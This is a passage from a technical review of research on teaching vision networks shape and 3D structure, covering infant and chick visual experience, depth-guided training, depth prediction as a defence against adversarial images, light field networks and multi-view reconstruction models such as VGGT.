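Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used BabyView as video. Their network, ZWM, receives two frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It sees all of the first frame, f₁, but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, f₂, and has to predict the rest:

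loss = average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, visible patches of f₂)‖²

Here Ψ is the network, and the loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted pixels. The few visible patches are too sparse to show what the objects look like, so the network must get their appearance from the first frame. It then uses the patches to infer how the objects and the camera moved.

Aw and colleagues get answers from the trained network without training a probe on labels. They change the network's input slightly and compare its predictions with and without the change. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other pixels move with it in the prediction. To measure depth, they use the network to track points between the two images of a stereo pair, which gives the disparity.

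After learning from BabyView alone, ZWM judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. MiDaS was about as accurate, but it estimates depth from a single picture, while ZWM's method needs two. ZWM also came close to specialised supervised networks at tracking points and separating objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tests, and training on roughly 7,000 hours of more varied video brought little improvement.

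Aw and colleagues tested whether networks could predict what happens when a hand moves an object, for example when it pulls out the lower of two stacked objects. ZWM trained on BabyView and the standard V-JEPA 2 were both nearly perfect in almost every category, but V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView was not. This suggests that the training task matters a great deal when video is limited. However, the test favoured ZWM because it supplied one full frame and a few patches of the next, exactly as in ZWM's training.

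A more tightly controlled comparison changed only which patches were visible. One version of the network was trained on all of one frame and a tenth of the other, and a second version on just over half of each, so the total visible area was the same. The second version did much worse when the team got answers by shifting patches. Oddly, the two did about equally well when the team matched similar features between frames. The training task seems to have changed how easily one could use what the network had learned about motion more than how much it had learned.

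Aw and colleagues also used the networks to predict brain responses to pictures in people and monkeys. In the later visual areas, V-JEPA 2's best score dropped by 10.4% when it was trained on BabyView instead of its usual data, while ZWM's dropped by about 2%. This comparison is harder to interpret because V-JEPA 2 went from a million hours of video to 868, a far larger cut than ZWM's. Aw and colleagues did not test whether ZWM can name objects, so their results don't show whether it would favour shape over texture.

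### Newborn chicks and their simulated counterparts

Head-camera studies can't show which part of an infant's experience matters, because researchers can't raise an infant without one part of it, such as sideways movement. Chicks allow much stricter experiments. They walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see from then on. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how chicks raised with a single object can recognise it from new viewpoints.

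In one such experiment, Justin Wood raised each chick in a white chamber where the only object was a figure on a screen. The figure turned once every six seconds and had a different shape and colour on each of its two faces. The chicks became able to recognise shapes. Critics of learning theories can cite this as evidence that shape perception is innate, since one object seems far too little to learn it from.

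*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether a network could learn shape perception from the same experience as the chicks. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a virtual chick as it walked and turned its head. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of viewing. They trained vision transformers of four sizes with contrastive learning, treating images within about 300 milliseconds of each other as related.

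The test used 16 new objects, combining four shapes with four colours. If the network gave more similar representations to objects of the same shape than to objects of the same colour, it counted as shape-based. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training in the virtual chamber, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. Pandey and colleagues then restricted what the virtual chick saw, and repeated the experiments with CNNs:

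| Virtual chick's experience | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement of body and head | Shape, except the smallest | Shape |
| No head movements | Partial at best | Shape |
| Jumps between places, with no views in between | Partial | Shape |
| Jumps only nearer or farther | Partial | Shape |
| Jumps only from side to side | Mostly partial | Shape |
| Images in random order | Colour | No shape learning |

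Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers learn shape from many different views linked in time. The random-order result is weaker support for this than it looks, because shuffling does more than remove continuity. The training task teaches the network to represent neighbouring images similarly, and after shuffling those images have no particular connection. The restricted conditions are better evidence. When the team trained ten more networks of one size with side-to-side jumps only, four learned shape, compared with nine of ten given free movement. The CNNs needed far less variety, so how much experience a network needs depends on the assumptions about images built into its architecture.

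However, the transformers needed more than movement to learn shape. In a separate experiment on video from adults' head cameras, they learned it only when the software randomly altered the images' colours or turned some of them grey. Without these changes they still grouped objects by colour, even when the software blurred, flipped or cropped the images. The colour changes make colour an unreliable clue to which images belong together, much as Stylized-ImageNet did for texture.

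Pandey and colleagues suggest that the eye does this naturally, because colour-sensitive cells are concentrated in the centre of the human retina. They replaced the artificial alterations with a simulated retina that kept colour in the centre of the image and turned the rest grey. Networks learned shape when the coloured region was small and colour when it was large. With a more realistic retina, which also blurred the periphery and moved its centre around the scene, networks learned shape even when the coloured region was larger. However, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge, the retina's colourless cells work mainly in dim light and saturate in daylight. A mostly grey image therefore understates how much colour people see during the day.

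The study is also less informative about 3D shape than its title suggests. The figure on the screen was flat, the main test used one picture of each object, and a network could pass that test by comparing outlines. The study also didn't test shape against texture, the conflict that matters most for networks trained on photographs. Chicks don't rely on outlines alone. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, they recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

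### Too little data, or the wrong way of learning

Linsley and Serre suspect that results from first-person video have been disappointing because the datasets are too small. Long and colleagues tested this by training DINOv2 on between 1% and 100% of SAYCam combined with half of BabyView, then extrapolating the trend. They estimated that DINOv2 would need more than ten million hours of video, or about 2,700 years of a child's waking life, to match people or a network trained on ImageNet.

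That trend implies a gain of roughly six percentage points at most for each tenfold increase in video. A child of two and a half has been awake for about 9,000 hours, and DINOv2 trained on that much video would still score below 60% on ImageNet. The exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate the trend to more than 7,000 times the available data, and Orhan's earlier estimates with other methods were both higher and lower. ImageNet is also an odd benchmark for comparison with a toddler, because it includes many dog breeds that a toddler has no reason to know. Still, the gains are so small that more video of the same kind is unlikely to make this training method succeed.

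The number of images isn't the obstacle either. ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs produced a far better network than BabyView's 16 million frames. ImageNet has more variety, with a thousand different cups where a home has perhaps ten. A lack of variety is the most plausible version of the small-data explanation, and if it is right, recording more homes would help more than recording the same homes for longer. Ego4D supports this only modestly, since training on video from its 931 people gave a gain of just two points over video from SAYCam's three children.

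There is better evidence that the training task matters. Trained on the same 430 hours of BabyView, DINOv2 reached 52.2% on ImageNet, while MoCo v3, another self-supervised method, reached only 27.3%. ZWM learned to judge depth and separate objects from 132 hours of one child's video, and Pandey and colleagues' networks switched from colour to shape when only the alterations to their training images changed. With the right task, a few hundred hours or less can be enough for motion, depth and simple outlines. Nobody has yet shown the same for naming objects, where both explanations remain open.

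Infants may also learn more from repetition than current networks do. The 2025 study of head-camera video from 87 family mealtimes argues that infants can generalise from so few examples because they see individual objects repeatedly. The fiftieth view of the same cup adds very little for a method that treats frames as separate photographs, but a method that related the views to one another could use them to learn the cup's shape.

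Infants also know something about their own movements, and they choose what to look at and pick up. Orhan and colleagues listed the lack of this information as a limitation in 2020. BabyView's motion sensors now supply part of it, but neither DINOv2 nor ZWM used the sensor data. Training on that data is an obvious next step, because the network that Bonnen and colleagues found to match people at judging 3D shape learned from camera positions as well as images.

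## Learning from depth maps and single-image reconstruction

A depth map gives a network the distances it would otherwise have to work out from movement or a second camera. ImageNet's photographs have no depth maps, so most researchers estimate them with another network and treat the estimates as if a sensor had measured them. Depth-estimation networks such as MiDaS, DPT and ZoeDepth learned from scenes with known depth, so any 3D information they provide is second-hand and includes their mistakes.

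Depth can be used in training as an extra input alongside colour, as a second output to predict, or as a target that a 3D model of the scene must reproduce. A model that takes depth as an input normally needs a depth map for every test image too. The other two uses need depth only during training, so they test more directly whether depth has changed the encoder.

### Depth as an extra input

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Aithal, Goyal and colleagues added a fourth, DPT's depth estimate, in *Leveraging the Third Dimension in Contrastive Learning* (2023). They trained networks with several self-supervised methods, including BYOL, which learns to predict the representation of one altered copy of a photograph from another.

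To save computation, they estimated depth once for each training photograph and cropped or flipped the map along with the picture. The two copies of a photograph therefore had different colours but matching depth, so the network learned to rely on depth alone. They countered this with "depth dropout", which randomly sets the whole depth channel to zero. The table shows accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur.

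| Network | Clean photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, colour only | 85.3 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| With depth, no dropout | 84.4 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| With depth, dropped half the time | 88.0 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Same network, depth set to zero at test | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Without depth at test time, about half of the gain remained on clean photographs and ImageNet-3DCC, and less than a third on ImageNet-C. The gain that remained is evidence that training with depth improved how the network processes colour images. The part that was lost depended on DPT's depth estimates at test time, and DPT was itself trained on 1.4 million images.

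On the full ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the depth channel gained 1.8 points on both sets of damaged images and lost 0.4 on clean ones. The model also had depth at test time, so the effect on the encoder alone may be smaller.

Aithal and colleagues also used depth to redraw each photograph from a slightly shifted camera position, and added the redrawn copies to the training data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this made BYOL 4.1 points more accurate on blurred images but 2.2 points less accurate on noisy ones. The redrawn copies contain visible flaws, especially after large shifts, so the network may partly have learned to tolerate this kind of image damage rather than to represent 3D structure.

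### Depth as a second prediction task

When depth is a second task, one encoder usually feeds two decoders, one for the main task and one for depth. The loss adds their errors, so both tasks shape the encoder. In *Depth-Guided Contrastive Learning for 2D Representations with 3D Spatial Awareness*, Zeng and Vergauwen (2026) compared this arrangement with other ways of using the same depth maps. They started from MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

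Predicting depth raised the score on PASCAL segmentation from 65.3 to 68.6. Training the network to match each photograph with its own depth map gave 69.6, and the proposed method, DGCL, gave 70.7.

DGCL first uses the depth map to give each pixel an approximate position in space. If a pixel lies at column u and row v of an image of width w and height h, and has depth d, its position is

p = d × ((u − w/2)/f, (v − h/2)/f, 1)

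where f is the focal length, or a guess at it. The software then picks six random "anchor" pixels. For every pixel in the image, the anchor nearest to it in space counts as its match and the other five as non-matches, and the InfoNCE loss pulls and pushes their representations accordingly. The process repeats with 64 sets of anchors. Only the order of the distances matters, so the unknown scale of the scene does no harm.

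If a mug stands a metre in front of a wall, a pixel on its rim may touch a wall pixel in the picture, but DGCL will match the rim pixel with an anchor elsewhere on the mug, whatever pattern is printed there. To check that depth was responsible, Zeng and Vergauwen also tried a flat depth map, which leaves only closeness within the picture. The flat map raised the COCO object detection score from 36.5 to just 37.0, while maps from the smallest MiDaS model raised it to 38.7 and better maps to at most 39.4. Rough depth is enough, probably because the encoder reduces the picture to a 7 by 7 grid.

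These results show that depth can improve an encoder and that the form of the task matters, but they are weaker evidence that the encoder learns to recognize objects by shape. Detection and segmentation depend on finding where objects end, and depth often changes abruptly at those edges. Training with object outlines drawn by people, without class names, reached 69.8 on the same PASCAL test, so much of the benefit may come from learning to separate objects from their surroundings. A network could do that and still recognize the objects by texture.

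### How 3D-Prior reconstructs a scene from one photograph

Aygün and colleagues aimed more directly at shape. Their method, 3D-Prior, starts with a trained DINOv2 encoder and continues its training on ImageNet's photographs, without labels. Each photograph goes through four steps:

1. DINOv2 processes the photograph, and the method combines the outputs of its last four layers into a 16 by 16 grid of features.
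2. A decoder converts this grid into a triplane, which consists of three flat grids of features at right angles to one another, like the floor and two adjoining walls of a room. To describe a point in the room, the software finds the nearest spot on each grid, reads the features there and passes them to a small network. This network returns a colour and a density for the point.
3. Volume rendering turns these colours and densities into a picture and a depth map, each 256 by 256 pixels.
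4. The loss compares the picture with the original photograph and the depth map with ZoeDepth's estimate.

The triplane keeps the method's computing demands manageable. Its three grids of 128 by 128 cells have about 49,000 cells in total, whereas a full 3D grid at the same resolution would have about 2.1 million.

Volume rendering, which neural radiance fields also use, here samples 16 points along each pixel's line of sight. The density at point i determines an opacity aᵢ between 0 and 1. The point's weight is its opacity multiplied by the share of light that gets past all the nearer points:

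wᵢ = aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

The pixel's colour is the weighted sum of the points' colours, and its depth is the weighted sum of their distances. For example, if three points at 1, 2 and 3 m have opacities of 0, 0.9 and 0.9, their weights are 0, 0.9 and 0.09. The depth is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 = 2.07 m, close to the first solid surface. Every operation is differentiable, so training can use the error in the rendered depth to adjust the triplane, the decoder and the encoder.

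Learning to reconstruct scenes could damage what DINOv2 already knows about recognising objects. 3D-Prior therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and penalises the new one for drifting away from it, a technique called distillation. The full loss is

L = λ_rgb L_rgb + λ_depth L_depth + λ_dist L_dist + λ_norm L_norm

For a batch of B photographs, the four terms are:

- L_rgb = (1/B) Σ ‖I − I_rec‖₂, the difference between the photograph I and its reconstruction.
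- L_depth = (1/B) Σ ‖D − D_rec‖₂, the difference between ZoeDepth's map D and the rendered one.
- L_dist = (1/B) Σ ‖f(I) − f_teach(I)‖₂, the difference between the new encoder's representation and the frozen copy's.
- L_norm = Σ ‖Δ‖₁, the total density Δ at the sampled points, which discourages the decoder from filling the room with haze.

The weights are 0.1 for the picture, 1 for depth, 1 for distillation and 0.001 for density. After ten passes through ImageNet, the team discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

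The loss evaluates the reconstruction only from the position where the photograph was taken, so it doesn't measure whether the network has predicted the back of an object correctly. The triplane can represent a whole scene, but training constrains little beyond the visible surfaces.

### What 3D-Prior changed

Aygün and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on altered images. Each cell of the table gives accuracy before and after 3D-Prior. The last two columns use PUG's rendered scenes with unusual textures or sizes.

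| DINOv2 encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | PUG, texture | PUG, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.1 → 81.4 | 53.7 → 54.6 | 41.2 → 41.8 | 20.7 → 21.2 | 26.8 → 26.9 |
| ViT-B | 84.5 → 85.1 | 63.3 → 65.9 | 50.6 → 52.4 | 25.3 → 26.2 | 32.2 → 33.4 |
| ViT-L | 86.3 → 86.5 | 74.4 → 75.9 | 59.3 → 59.5 | 34.5 → 36.4 | 42.7 → 43.2 |

Every score rose, and the extra training used only ImageNet photographs, so the encoder's improvement on paintings and sketches did not come from seeing more of them. But the gains were small. 3D-Prior added 2.6 points on ImageNet-R, while replacing ViT-B with ViT-L, without any 3D training, added 11.1. On PUG's altered textures, where a network that relied on shape should do well, the improved ViT-B was still wrong about three-quarters of the time. Meta has since replaced this 2023 encoder with DINOv3, so the results are now useful mainly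 for comparing training methods.

3D-Prior made almost no difference on ImageNet-3DCC. Averaged over the nine kinds of image corruption that Aygün and colleagues list for ViT-B, accuracy rose by about 0.1 points, less than the gain on clean photographs. The largest gain was half a point, for one kind of motion blur. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.3% under simulated sensor noise and rose by 0.2 points in simulated fog.

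Shape bias also rose, by more in larger encoders. Aygün and colleagues take this and the robustness scores as evidence that a stronger shape bias makes representations more robust. Their results support this for paintings and sketches but not for noise, fog or bad lighting. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) had already found that training first on edge maps increased shape bias without consistently improving robustness to corrupted images.

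Depth and recognition did not improve together either. ViT-B gained the most on ImageNet-R, yet its error in a linear depth test on the NYU rooms barely changed, from 0.399 to 0.398. ViT-S's error fell much more, from 0.499 to 0.438, but it gained only 0.9 points on ImageNet-R. Tests with a more powerful depth decoder showed improvements in all three encoders, but the amount of easily readable depth information does not predict how much recognition benefits.

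Aygün and colleagues' only evidence that the encoders agree more closely with people is shape bias. They did not measure error consistency or compare the encoders with human importance maps.

### Which parts of 3D-Prior matter

The team removed parts of the method from ViT-B to see what each contributed:

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
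| Full 3D-Prior | 85.1 | 65.9 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary decoder instead of a triplane | 84.3 | 63.1 | 50.7 |
| No distillation | 70.7 | 34.2 | 22.9 |
| From scratch, reconstruction only | 14.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 |

The version with an ordinary decoder still predicted the photograph and its depth but had no explicit 3D model, and the gain disappeared. This comparison, the most informative in the study, makes it unlikely that further training on ImageNet photographs explains the improvement, and it shows that predicting ZoeDepth's maps is not enough alone. It is less clear why the triplane helps. It may force the encoder to represent a scene in a spatially consistent form, or the triplane decoder may just train the encoder better. The comparison doesn't include a version with the triplane but without depth targets, which would show whether depth contributes anything.

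Without distillation, accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost 14 points, so the reconstruction task alone made the encoder's features less useful for naming objects. This counts against the strong form of the 3D argument, in which learning 3D structure leads naturally to recognition by shape.

Training from scratch suggests the same, although 14.4% may slightly understate what the method can do. If that network had the same ten passes through the data as the others, it was trained far less than contrastive networks, which often get 200 or more. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that single-image reconstruction can build a good representation of objects by itself, though it slightly improves the one DINOv2 has already learned.

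Robustness scores stayed much the same when the team used 100,000 photographs instead of about 1.2 million, for the same number of training steps. This result does not support Linsley and Serre's suggestion that 3D training has lacked data, though they had in mind first-person video, not depth estimated from still photographs.

### Depth prediction as a defence against attack

Some researchers have added depth prediction for a different purpose, to make networks harder to fool with adversarial examples. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's loss L, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

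x_adv = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps like this and recalculates the direction each time. Here ε is in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued that a network that performs several tasks should be harder to attack. The pixel changes that spoil its segmentation may not be the ones that spoil its depth estimate, so an attacker targeting both has to compromise. If two tasks' gradients are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large as either one. This factor is 0.71 for unrelated tasks, 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for identical tasks, which give no protection.

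This calculation doesn't cover an attacker who targets only segmentation and ignores the depth output. Mao and colleagues tested that case on indoor scenes with 110 pairs of tasks. Under PGD with ε = 4, adding a second task helped in 90 of them. Segmentation alone scored 13.4 under attack, and adding depth raised this by 45%, to about 19.3.

However, that figure was for depth measured along the camera's line of view. When depth was measured as straight-line distance, which is nearly the same information, the improvement was only 12%. Learning to find distinctive points in the flat image gave an 18% improvement. So the benefit doesn't seem to come from 3D structure in particular, and it is sensitive to details such as the scale of the outputs.

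Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, reported larger gains without any depth labels. Their network learned segmentation from 2,975 street scenes and depth from about 29,000 frames of driving video. It estimated the distance to each pixel, while a second network estimated how the camera had moved. Training used both estimates to reconstruct the current frame from a neighbouring one and penalised differences from the real frame. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 8, the network trained on both tasks kept 31.9% of its normal segmentation score, compared with 9.6% for a network trained on segmentation alone. It also did better under PGD attacks and random noise.

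The depth task brought in ten times as many images, which could explain part of this. When Klingner and colleagues stopped the depth error from adjusting the encoder, segmentation of undamaged images was still better than without video, because the video frames still affected the network's internal averages. They concluded that at least part of the benefit came from the variety of images.

The idea did poorly in a much larger test. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) trained 935 networks on combinations of eleven tasks. They confirmed the earlier result for attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image. When the attack limited the change to each pixel, as FGSM does, extra tasks did not reliably help, and protection was unreliable for any ε above 4. With larger encoders and one task under attack, 80% of the multitask networks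 were more vulnerable than single-task networks.

Their results for segmentation with added depth show that a defence can look effective when it is tested against only one attack. The PGD attack increased segmentation error by 82% when the network predicted segmentation alone, and by 86% when it also predicted depth. Adjusting the balance between the two tasks cut the increase to 52%. But under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size as it goes, the increase was 92% for the adjusted network and 89% for segmentation alone, so the adjustment had made the network harder for PGD to search without making it more robust.

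Ghamizi and colleagues still found that a carefully chosen second task could help, and *GAT* (2023) reports good results from combining extra tasks with training on adversarial examples. Mao and colleagues had already found that adding depth prediction to this kind of training raised a network's segmentation score by up to 2.4 points. Depth prediction may therefore modestly improve adversarial training, an established defence, but it isn't a reliable defence by itself. The depth experiments also tested attacks on segmentation and depth estimation, not object recognition, so they provide little evidence about whether a network that recognises objects by shape is harder to fool.

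### 3D-aware training since 2025

More recent methods give the encoder a fuller 3D target than a single depth map. *Splat and Distill* (2026) converts DINOv2's features into a 3D reconstruction of the scene, renders those features from new viewpoints and trains a second copy of the encoder to reproduce them. The target now changes with the viewpoint, which addresses the main limitation of 3D-Prior's fixed camera. The resulting encoder improved at estimating depth and surface normals, at segmentation and at matching points between views. These tasks mostly test 3D knowledge rather than robustness in recognising objects.

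Huang and colleagues compared the video generator CogVideoX with Aether, a version fine-tuned on 3D tasks. The fine-tuning reduced the error in locating points on the DL3DV scenes from 1.748 to 1.566, but they found that it can weaken performance on other kinds of data.

A different approach is to build 3D structure into the classifier, so that identifying an object depends on it. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) introduced CAVE, which compares image features with a simple 3D volume for each category. CAVE identified 99.4% of unobstructed objects in the Pascal3D+ dataset. The 3D structure helped when objects were partly hidden. With 20% to 40% of the image covered, CAVE's accuracy fell only slightly, while rival methods lost about ten points. It gave no advantage over the best rival on images with unusual poses, shapes, textures, backgrounds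 or weather, where CAVE scored 81.4% and LF-CBM, which does not use 3D volumes, scored 83.6%.

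## Learning from several views of the same scene

3D-Prior's training never checks what the network has inferred about the back of an object. A second photograph from another position provides that check. Unlike using one image with a depth map, using two photographs requires finding which points in them correspond and working out how the camera moved between them.

One equation links these problems to depth. Suppose a point appears in the first image at pixel x₁, written as (u, v, 1), and lies at depth d. Let K be the matrix that describes the camera's focal length and image centre, and let the second camera differ from the first by a rotation R and a shift t. The point then appears in the second image at

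x₂ ∼ K(R d K⁻¹x₁ + t)

where ∼ means "after dividing by the third coordinate". Depth and camera movement together determine the correspondence. In the other direction, enough correspondences determine the camera's movement and the depths, apart from the overall scale.

A mistake about depth therefore causes a mismatch between the predicted and actual second image. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 1 m straight ahead shifts by 100 pixels when the camera moves 20 cm sideways. A network that places the point at 80 cm would predict a shift of 125 pixels, 25 more than the actual shift.

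### Light field networks

A light field gives the colour seen along every ray through the empty space around a scene's objects. If nothing moves and the lighting stays fixed, it contains every possible picture of the scene. In *Light Field Networks*, Sitzmann, Rezchikov and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to act as light fields. Each network takes a ray as input and outputs a colour. The ray is described by its direction d and the cross product p × d, where p is any point on the ray.

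To draw a picture, software computes the ray through each pixel and runs the network once on it. A neural radiance field needs tens or hundreds of evaluations per ray because it has to locate the surface along the ray.

A light field network never outputs a surface, but one can calculate depth from how its colours change. Take two parallel lines a distance D apart, and label each ray by the positions s and t where it crosses them. On a matte surface, all the rays that meet at one point have the same colour c. If the point lies on the second line, those rays share the same t, so the colour changes with t but not with s. If it lies on the first line, the colour changes only with s. In general, the point's distance from the first line, measured along the ray, is

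distance = D × (∂c/∂t) / (∂c/∂s + ∂c/∂t)

The formula fails where the colour doesn't change, just as stereo matching fails on a blank wall. A light field network can also give one point different colours from different directions, though a point on a solid matte object looks the same colour from every direction. Sitzmann and colleagues overcame this for simple scenes by training the network on many of them, so that it learned which light fields are plausible.

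That training also lets a network infer a light field from a single photograph. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared one version with people in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*. In this version, a ResNet-50 summarises the photograph in 256 numbers. A second network converts these into the parameters of a third, which represents the object's light field. Software then draws the object from a chosen camera position, and the loss is the squared difference between this drawing and the true picture.

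The choice of camera position determines what the 256 numbers must contain. A compressed copy of the photograph is enough if the network only has to redraw it, but to draw the object from another side, the network has to infer the parts that the photograph doesn't show.

### Matching objects across viewpoints

O'Connell and colleagues tested whether this training makes networks more like people. Each trial showed three images of objects from one category, such as chairs, with one image at the top of the screen and two below. One of the lower images showed the top object from a different direction, and 200 people recruited online had to pick it. The images came from ShapeNet, a collection of computer-modelled objects. The team trained networks on 30,565 objects from 13 categories and tested on other objects from those categories.

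The researchers took each network's answer to be the lower image whose representation was more similar to the top image's. They also measured how closely each network's right and wrong answers followed average human accuracy on each trial. The "multi-view" networks in the table learned from pairs of views of ShapeNet objects.

| Observer | Accuracy | Similarity to people, trial by trial | Similarity expected from accuracy alone |
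|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CNNs, ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CNNs, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Multi-view autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Multi-view CNN | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Light field network, 256 numbers | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Light field network, parameters | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The light field network reached human accuracy, and the multi-view CNN came close. The networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet did no better than ordinary ones, although that training gives them a strong shape bias. Preferring shape over texture when naming an object is evidently a different ability from recognising a particular shape from a new angle.

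The similarity scores are cosine similarities, which depend heavily on accuracy. If people found every trial equally hard, a network with accuracy a whose errors fell on random trials would score √a, the figure in the last column. The multi-view networks all score within about 0.01 of that figure. The scores are therefore very weak evidence that any of these networks makes its mistakes on the same trials as people, although the light field network and the multi-view CNN are about as accurate as people.

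The team then searched hundreds of thousands of pairs of objects for trials that ImageNet-trained CNNs got wrong. On the hardest set, those CNNs were right 14% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while people stayed above 83%. The light field network's accuracy was within one standard deviation of the human average at every level of difficulty.

### What makes multi-view training work

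*Approaching human 3D shape perception with neurally mappable models* (O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the training task. The researchers first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then redraws it, and it was right on 46% of the trials chosen to defeat CNNs. Supplying the camera's position during training made no difference. When they instead trained the autoencoder to redraw the object from a different position, its accuracy rose to 81%. The training objects were the same throughout, so the gain came from having to relate two views.

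The multi-view CNN scored 83% on these trials, though it never drew anything or received a camera position. Its contrastive task was only to give two views of one object similar representations. The result shows that good matching requires neither drawing nor known camera positions. It doesn't show which features the CNN used, because the test does not separate shape from colour or texture.

O'Connell told MIT Quest's *Training Machines to See in 3D* that the biggest surprise was that architecture mattered much less than training. The published figures mostly support this. Single-view versions of all three architectures scored below 60%, and multi-view versions scored between 78% and 93%. But the single-view CNN had been trained only to sort objects into 13 categories, which didn't require it to tell one chair from another. The autoencoder comparison is fairer. It is also unclear why the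 light field network outperformed the others, because it differs from the CNN in both architecture and training task.

The human-level results did not extend to new kinds of object. The team retrained the networks, leaving out cars, planes and chairs in turn, and tested them on the missing category, again using trials that were hard for CNNs. All the networks did much worse. In the 2023 version, the best multi-view network was 7.6 to 10.1 standard deviations less similar to people than people were to one another. On planes, transformers trained on ImageNet photographs were slightly more similar to people than any multi-view network was.

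People have seen many cars and chairs, so the researchers also tested abstract shapes that they had generated to be unfamiliar to everyone. People averaged 65% on these and the light field network 64%. The network's answers matched people's no more often than they would if the errors of each were randomly placed. The similar averages mean little because both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

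The networks may have fallen short because they were trained on only thirteen categories, far fewer than a child encounters. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that larger collections might close the gap. Children also don't see objects from random directions. The 2023 version cites research in which toddlers aged 18 to 24 months favoured flat-on views of the objects they handled. Those who did so more often were later better at recognising the objects' 3D shapes.

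### From pairs of images to whole scenes

A family of transformers trained on real and synthetic scenes is not limited to a few kinds of isolated object. *DUSt3R* (2023) takes two images and produces a point map for each, which gives every pixel a 3D position in the first camera's coordinates. If the tip of a lamp appears in both images, its two pixels must receive the same 3D coordinates. Two depth maps would not require this, because each measures distance from its own camera. To produce correct point maps, the network has to solve the correspondence and camera problems together.

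The correct positions come from the training data. As *D²USt3R* (2025) sets out, software uses each supplied depth map D to place the pixels in space, then uses the supplied camera positions to convert them to the first camera's coordinates:

X = P₁P₂⁻¹ h(K⁻¹D)

Here P₁ and P₂ convert scene positions to positions relative to each camera, and h adds a fourth coordinate that lets one matrix both rotate and shift a point. The loss is the distance between the predicted and correct positions. Before comparing them, DUSt3R divides each set of positions by their average distance from the origin, so that overall scale doesn't affect the loss.

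*Grounding Image Matching in 3D with MASt3R* (2024) adds a second output to DUSt3R, a feature for each pixel that can be matched directly between images. It also keeps the true scale when the training data supply it. Both networks take only two images at a time, so reconstructing a larger scene means processing many pairs and then fitting the results together.

Newer networks process all the images at once. VGGT still expresses everything relative to the first image, while Pi3 (2025) uses no fixed reference view. On ETH3D, a collection of photographs of static scenes, Pi3 placed 99.6% of depths within the usual 25% margin, and VGGT 97.4%.

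### How VGGT turns images into geometry

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly standard transformer with almost no built-in assumptions about geometry. It takes from one to several hundred images as input. DINOv2 first divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a feature vector for each patch, so a square image 518 pixels wide yields 1,369 vectors.

VGGT then adds five more vectors to each image. One collects information about the camera, and the other four, called registers, give the network extra working space. These vectors have different starting values for the first image than for the rest, which marks it as the reference.

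The main part of the network alternates between two kinds of attention, an operation that updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from other vectors. In frame attention, a patch can draw only on patches from its own image. In global attention, it can draw on every patch in every image, so a patch showing a chair leg can use information from a patch showing the same leg from across the room. VGGT has 24 layers of each kind. On ETH3D, its error in locating points was 0.709, compared with 0.827 for a network of the same size that used only global attention.

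Separate output stages, called heads, then read the results:

- The camera head produces nine numbers per image: four for the camera's rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view.
- The depth head produces a depth map and a confidence value for each pixel.
- The point head produces a point map, also with confidence values.
- The tracking head produces features for following chosen points from image to image.

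These outputs overlap, since depth and camera position together determine where every point lies, but learning all of them still helped. The point error rose from 0.709 to 0.834 without the camera loss, but only to 0.727 without the depth loss, so learning camera positions evidently helped more than learning depth in locating points across several images. After training, combining the depth and camera outputs gave more accurate positions than the point head did.

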